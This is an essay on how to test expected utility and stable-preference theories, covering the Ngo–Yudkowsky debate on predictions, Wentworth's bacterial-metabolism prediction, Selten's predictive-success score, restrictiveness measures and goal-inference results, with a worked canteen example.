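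The philosopher Donald Davidson, who ran experiments on choice in the 1950s, pointed out that one can always claim that a person's preferences changed. People make choices one after another, so someone who picks A over B, then B over C, then C over A may have changed her mind along the way. In an experiment he ran with Merrill Carlsmith, people chose between the same pairs of options in six sessions, and such cyclical choices gradually disappeared even though nobody was rewarded for being consistent. People's choices evidently do change during experiments, and a theory that assumes fixed preferences couldn't have predicted the whole series.

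We can still test this claim. If we present the menus in random order, a drifting taste will produce violations on all of them, whereas an effect of a particular menu will appear only when that menu is presented. If we suspect a specific cause, we can measure its effect separately, as researchers did with hungry starlings.

It is better to measure people's beliefs before they act. If we ask someone afterwards why she left her umbrella at home, she may invent a forecast that fits her choice. Before she leaves, we could ask her whether she expects rain, or offer her a small bet on it.

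A defender of the theory can reasonably blame a failed prediction on the effort of thinking when little is at stake. If someone needs an hour to find out which of two phone contracts is cheaper, and the difference is 3 euros a year, it makes sense for her to guess. If the difference is 300 euros and she still guesses, the defender has to say that an hour of her time is worth more than 300 euros, which we can check by seeing what she charges for an hour of equally dull work. We can also tell her which contract is cheaper. If she still takes the more expensive one, the effort of comparing them doesn't explain her choice.

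### Repairs that predict something new

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists were entitled to protect a theory's central claims by changing its auxiliary assumptions, as long as the changes led to new predictions and some of those came true. He called a series of such changes progressive. He called a series degenerating if each change only accounted for facts that people already knew.

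Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory predicted, so in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. Astronomers looked there and found Neptune. He later attributed an oddity in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory eventually accounted for the orbit without it. Both proposals were respectable when Le Verrier made them, because astronomers could test each one by looking for the planet where he said it would be.

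Lakatos's test sets no deadline. Someone who believed in Vulcan could have gone on looking for decades, and a defender of expected utility can always hope that the missing outcome will turn up. Lakatos also thought that scientists don't, and shouldn't, give up a theory until they have a better one. So we have to compare the theory with its rivals as well as examine the repair.

### A request for advance predictions

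In their 2021 discussion, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued at length about whether consequentialism has ever predicted anything new. Yudkowsky had argued that very capable AI systems would choose actions by their predicted outcomes, and that this would make them dangerous. Ngo asked how much the predictive successes of expected utility theory in economics supported the theory behind this claim.

Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. Evolution shaped human brains for life on the savanna, and the same brains got people to the moon. Ngo said he was asking more narrowly for successful predictions that people had made using the theory. Yudkowsky said these were rare, because people had usually already made a shallower version of the prediction by common sense. For instance, evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, but this impresses nobody because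 everybody already knew it.

When Ngo pressed him, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI trained until it solves lots of novel problems will give weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and will use the products of those weights "(by default, usually, roughly)" to divide its resources between conflicting plans. Ngo asked again for predictions that had already succeeded. Yudkowsky answered that people want some things more than others, think some possibilities are more likely than others, and do what will probably get them what they want most. He added that if a regulation stops someone from making money, that person will look for a way around it.

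Ngo thought that what Yudkowsky had offered was better than nothing but reflected only shallow properties of the theory. He found it strange that a theory with such strong implications for things nobody can check yet implied so little about things people can check now. He also warned that people who have already seen the data easily overestimate how much it favours an elegant theory, and that falsifiable predictions are about the only reliable protection against this.

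Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He said that anyone who modestly declines to reason from them will still be using an implicit theory. He would love to have detailed advance predictions, he said, and was less confident without them. He also asked Ngo what this theory could predict that no other theory would, if people do choose by combining what they want with what they expect.

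Yudkowsky is right that old evidence can support a theory. The more surprising the evidence would be if the theory were false, the stronger the support, and it would be very surprising if creatures that never chose acts for their results had reached the moon. But the moon landings support the outcome-guidance claim much better than the expected-utility claim, because a space programme could succeed even if every engineer in it showed Allais's pattern when gambling. The prediction about regulations has the same limitation, since it follows from almost any theory on which people like money. No one can say how many exceptions would refute a prediction that holds "by default, usually, roughly" until someone specifies how often it should hold.

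In the comments after the transcript appeared, Yudkowsky wrote that Ngo was judging the theory by the wrong standard. He saw Newton's theory of gravity as a claim about the world and probability theory as a tool for reasoning, and thought that for a tool, we should ask how we know that a particular thing behaves as it describes. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the theory was definite enough to be wrong. Expected utility theory is well defined in a few artificial settings, but he feared that applying it elsewhere might be like applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows.

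### Bacteria and engines

John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, responded to the request with a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn a substance A into B and B back into A, which is useful because its surroundings sometimes contain plenty of one and little of the other. Doing both at once would waste energy, so Wentworth predicted that the bacterium will suppress one of the two pathways, depending on which substance is more abundant.

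His general version is that at any given time we can assign values to all the substances in the cell, including those that carry energy, such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. To see what this forbids, suppose that turning A into B uses up an energy carrier E, and that turning B into A gives nothing back. Write $v$ for a substance's value. If the cell runs both reactions, then

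$$v(A) + v(E) \le v(B) \quad\text{and}\quad v(B) \le v(A), \quad\text{so}\quad v(E) \le 0.$$

An assignment works only if energy has no value to the cell. This is the same kind of contradiction as a cycle in a shopper's purchases, but with reactions instead of bundles of fruit.

Wentworth also sketched a prediction for expected utility. If an organism stores a resource such as fat, the value of the store should be a weighted average of its values in the environments the organism might face later. The weights should be the same for everything the organism stores.

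He expected exceptions, because cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to react quickly, especially in their signalling networks. His fallback prediction was that where a cell seems to waste resources, biologists will usually find that the waste does something useful they hadn't understood. If they investigated an anomaly and found no such use, he said, it would count very heavily against expected utility theory.

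Another commenter objected that nothing seems able to refute the theory if a failed prediction only means that we have discovered something interesting about the cell, and nobody had named a result that would. Wentworth answered that the fallback claim, that there is something interesting to discover, is also a falsifiable prediction. Someone else compared the theory to thermodynamics, which sets a limit on how efficient an engine can be, called the Carnot limit. If an engine seemed to beat the limit, this commenter would look for a hidden source of energy before doubting thermodynamics, although enough such engines would eventually be convincing. A further comment pointed out that the limit applies only to *heat* engines, so an efficient electric motor is not a counterexample. A theory of choice needs its scope restricted in the same way, before an apparent counterexample turns up.

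The comparison makes the fallback look more testable than it is. An engineer can measure all the heat that goes into an engine and all the work that comes out, and so will know when the search for a hidden source is over. But nobody has a complete list of the ways a reaction might be useful to a cell. Researchers could fix this by agreeing on a stopping point. For example, they could disable one half of a wasteful cycle and grow the altered bacteria alongside normal ones in twenty conditions chosen beforehand. If the altered bacteria did at least as well in all twenty, the result would count against Wentworth's theory.

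Wentworth said he hadn't seen any results that bore on his predictions, and nobody seems to have published a test of them in this form since. Even a successful prediction would be weak evidence about how agents choose. Natural selection tends to remove waste, so a biologist could make the same prediction without using the concept of utility, and a bacterium can save energy without representing any outcome.

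### Passing a test that almost everyone passes

To allow for budget tests that are too easy, Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, used a score that the economist Reinhard Selten had studied. As Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, defines it, the score is

$$m = r - a,$$

where $r$ is the share of observations that fit the theory and $a$ is the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. In budget tests, researchers usually set $a$ to the chance that a random shopper passes, which is one minus Bronars's power.

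Suppose 95% of people pass a test that random choosers pass 89% of the time. The score is

$$0.95 - 0.89 = 0.06.$$

A theory scores close to 1 if it allows almost none of the possible choices and nearly everyone passes, and 0 if people pass no more often than random choosers would.

Real data can closely resemble this example. Demuynck (2015), in *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success*, applied the score to eight quarters of purchases by each of 671 Spanish households. He compared GARP with three theories of how people plan over time. The pass rates and shares in the table follow from the scores he reports.

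| Theory | Households that pass | Behaviour allowed | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP: one fixed ranking of bundles | 92% | 91% | 0.012 (−0.008 to 0.033) |
| Households plan ahead and value each quarter separately | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.001 (−0.002 to 0.004) |
| The same, but last quarter's smoking affects this quarter's wants | 26% | 23% | 0.033 (0.000 to 0.066) |
| The same, but smoking builds up an addiction that slowly wears off | 53% | 38% | 0.151 (0.113 to 0.188) |

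The stable-ranking claim has a pass rate of 92%, but random shoppers with the same budgets would have done about as well, so its score is near zero. The theory in the second row has nearly the same score because it rules out almost everything and only one household in the sample passes. A score near zero can therefore mean either that the test was too easy or that the theory failed a hard one, and we need both percentages to tell which. The addiction theory scored highest, although barely half the households fit it.

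Selten also considered the ratio $r/a$ and the fraction $(r-a)/(1-a)$. In the example with 95% and 89%, the ratio is 1.07 and the fraction is 0.55. The fraction is much higher than the difference $r-a$ because it divides that difference by the largest one possible on such an easy test. Selten showed that only the difference satisfies certain plausible requirements. The ratio is unreliable when a theory allows almost nothing. For the Spanish households, it would rank the theory with a single success first, with a ratio of 6.7, even though the uncertainty in that figure is enormous.

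The score also reflects how much a defence weakens the theory's predictions. Suppose that 60% of people choose from a set of three options, and from each pair of them, exactly as a fixed ranking requires. A ranking allows 6 of the 24 possible patterns, or 25%, so the score is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. If the defender now allows everyone one slip, all 24 patterns are allowed, so the pass rate and the share of patterns allowed both rise to 100% and the score falls to 0.

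### Theories with adjustable numbers

Many theories of risk contain numbers that researchers adjust to fit the data, and Selten's score can't compare such theories, as Einsiedler (2026) explains in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*. If people put a price on 25 gambles, each possible set of answers is a point in a 25-dimensional space. A theory with three adjustable numbers reaches only a surface with no volume in that space, so $a$ is 0 for every such theory. But such a surface can still pass close to almost every point, as a long enough thread can in a room.

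Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure how close the theory comes to being able to fit any data. They randomly generate sets of prices for gambles, excluding only implausible ones, such as a higher price for a plainly worse gamble. They fit the theory to each set as closely as possible, then divide the remaining error by the error of a naive rule that values every gamble at its average payout. The average of these fractions is the theory's *restrictiveness*. It is 0 if the theory can fit anything, and close to 1 if the theory barely improves on the naive rule.

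*Completeness* measures how well the theory predicts real answers. It is the theory's improvement on the naive rule, as a share of the largest improvement that any rule could make. For prospect theory and 25 gambles over gains, the errors give

$$\frac{98.32 - 63.75}{98.32 - 61.87} \approx 0.95.$$

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the theory's restrictiveness is only 0.29. On average, the theory removes 71% of the naive rule's error even when the people are made up.

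| Theory | Adjustable numbers | Completeness | Restrictiveness | Better on real answers than on random ones by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Prospect theory with a simpler weighting of probabilities | 2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Prospect theory with money valued in proportion to its amount | 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.18 | 0.81 | −0.01 |

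The last column is restrictiveness minus the share of the possible improvement that the theory misses on real answers. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest this as one of several ways to combine the two measures. By this standard, expected utility fit real people's answers no better than random ones. That is a bad result, but it covers only average answers and a single family of curves, in which the utility of $z$ francs is $z^\alpha$. Some of the individuals may well have maximized expected utility with different curves.

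When the researchers slightly varied the distribution used to generate random answers, prospect theory's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. It was also higher, at 0.50, for gambles with three possible prizes. Restrictiveness therefore depends on the set of questions as well as the theory, as does the power of a budget test.

Both measures let researchers choose the adjustable numbers after seeing the answers. Einsiedler instead draws them from the values found in earlier studies, so each theory's predictions are fixed beforehand. Prospect theory then keeps 66% of its completeness, expected utility keeps 85% of its own, and a theory of disappointment keeps only 3%. The disappointment theory could fit the answers, but someone who had read the earlier studies could hardly have used it to predict them. Einsiedler also finds that the formulas alone rule out little conceivable behaviour,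 and that the usual values of their numbers rule out most of the rest. Much of what these theories rule out therefore depends on values that a defender might be tempted to change after a failed prediction.

### Too many goals fit the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, argues that we can't choose between defences by taking the simplest. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a goal and a *planner*, which turns the goal into acts. The planner can be perfectly rational or make mistakes. If we know neither the goal nor the planner, many combinations of the two produce exactly the same behaviour.

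A man who keeps buying lottery tickets may want money and overestimate his chances. He may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what he does, as in the recipe that gives each of his acts a utility of 1. He may want the exact opposite and be perfectly irrational, so that he always does whatever serves his goal worst. Or he may have no goal and simply behave this way.

Simplicity doesn't favour the sensible explanation. Once we have described everything he does, we need only a few more words to add "and that is what he wants" or "and he wants the opposite". The sensible explanation has to specify his goal and his particular mistakes, which may well take longer. So we can't determine his goals from his behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone. We also need assumptions about how goals, beliefs and mistakes show themselves. When we ask him what he thinks his chances are,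 for example, we assume that his answer has something to do with his beliefs. That assumption is reasonable, but we can't establish it from his ticket purchases.

If we specify the goal first, we can measure how well it predicts behaviour. Matt MacDermott and colleagues do this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). For each level of success an agent could achieve at the goal, they predict that the agent will reach that level and otherwise act as randomly as possible. The score is the accuracy of the best of these predictions, minus the accuracy of guessing that all acts are equally likely.

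Suppose that half of all mornings are wet, and the goal is to carry an umbrella on those mornings and not on the others, with both mistakes equally bad. If a woman does what the goal requires with probability $p$ on each kind of morning, the score per morning, in bits, is

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The score is 1 if she never makes a mistake and about 0.28 if she gets it right 80% of the time. Another woman takes her umbrella on 80% of mornings whatever the weather, so she does what the goal requires on 80% of wet mornings but only 20% of dry ones. She scores 0 because the goal doesn't help us predict what she does.

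However, she would also score 0.28 for the goal of carrying an umbrella. Anyone who always acts the same way in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what they do. Someone who reliably does the opposite of what a goal requires also gets a high score, because low levels of success count too. We can use the measure to assess how well a particular goal predicts behaviour, but only if we limit the goals under consideration before we look at the behaviour.

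### One violation from start to finish

Suppose Omar eats lunch at a canteen where soup costs 4 euros and salad costs 5. On Monday he takes the soup. On Tuesday there is also a pie for 7 euros, and he takes the salad. Under the stable-ranking claim, with outcomes described by dish and price, he should have taken the soup or the pie. The following checks start with ordinary explanations and consider new outcomes only later, because new outcomes are the easiest to invent.

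1. Make sure that the theory forbade the choice. The portions and prices were the same on both days, Omar saw every dish, and the researchers wrote down their list of outcomes beforehand. So the violation is real.
2. Work out how often random choice would fail. There are six ways to choose from the two menus, and two of them break the contraction condition, so a random diner fails a third of the time. One violation by one person is not much to go on.
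3. Repeat the choices in random order. Over twenty lunches, Omar takes the soup on 9 of the 10 days without pie and the salad on 8 of the 10 days with it. If he preferred soup throughout and slipped one time in ten, he would take the salad that often less than once in a million such trials. A change of taste won't do either, because his taste would have to change back and forth with the menu.
4. Find out what he believes. Omar says the soup is probably stale on pie days, because the cook is busy. The researchers let him watch the cook make it fresh. He still takes the salad.
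5. Reduce the cost of thinking. They let him order the evening before, with as much time as he likes. Nothing changes.
6. Ask the defender for one missing outcome and a new prediction. The defender suggests that Omar enjoys resisting something heavy. If so, he should also take the salad when a greasy cheese sandwich replaces the pie.
7. Find a rival that predicts something else. A psychologist suggests that Omar takes whatever has the middle price. The sandwich costs 3 euros, so the soup is now in the middle, and the psychologist predicts soup. Omar takes the soup on 8 days out of 10.
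8. Record which claim failed. The stable-ranking claim is false of Omar's lunches, both with the original list of outcomes and with the pleasure of resisting added to it. The outcome-guidance claim may still be true, since he could be choosing the middle dish because he expects it to be decent value. To test that, the cook could ruin the soup with salt one day, let Omar taste it, and see whether he still orders it when it has the middle price.
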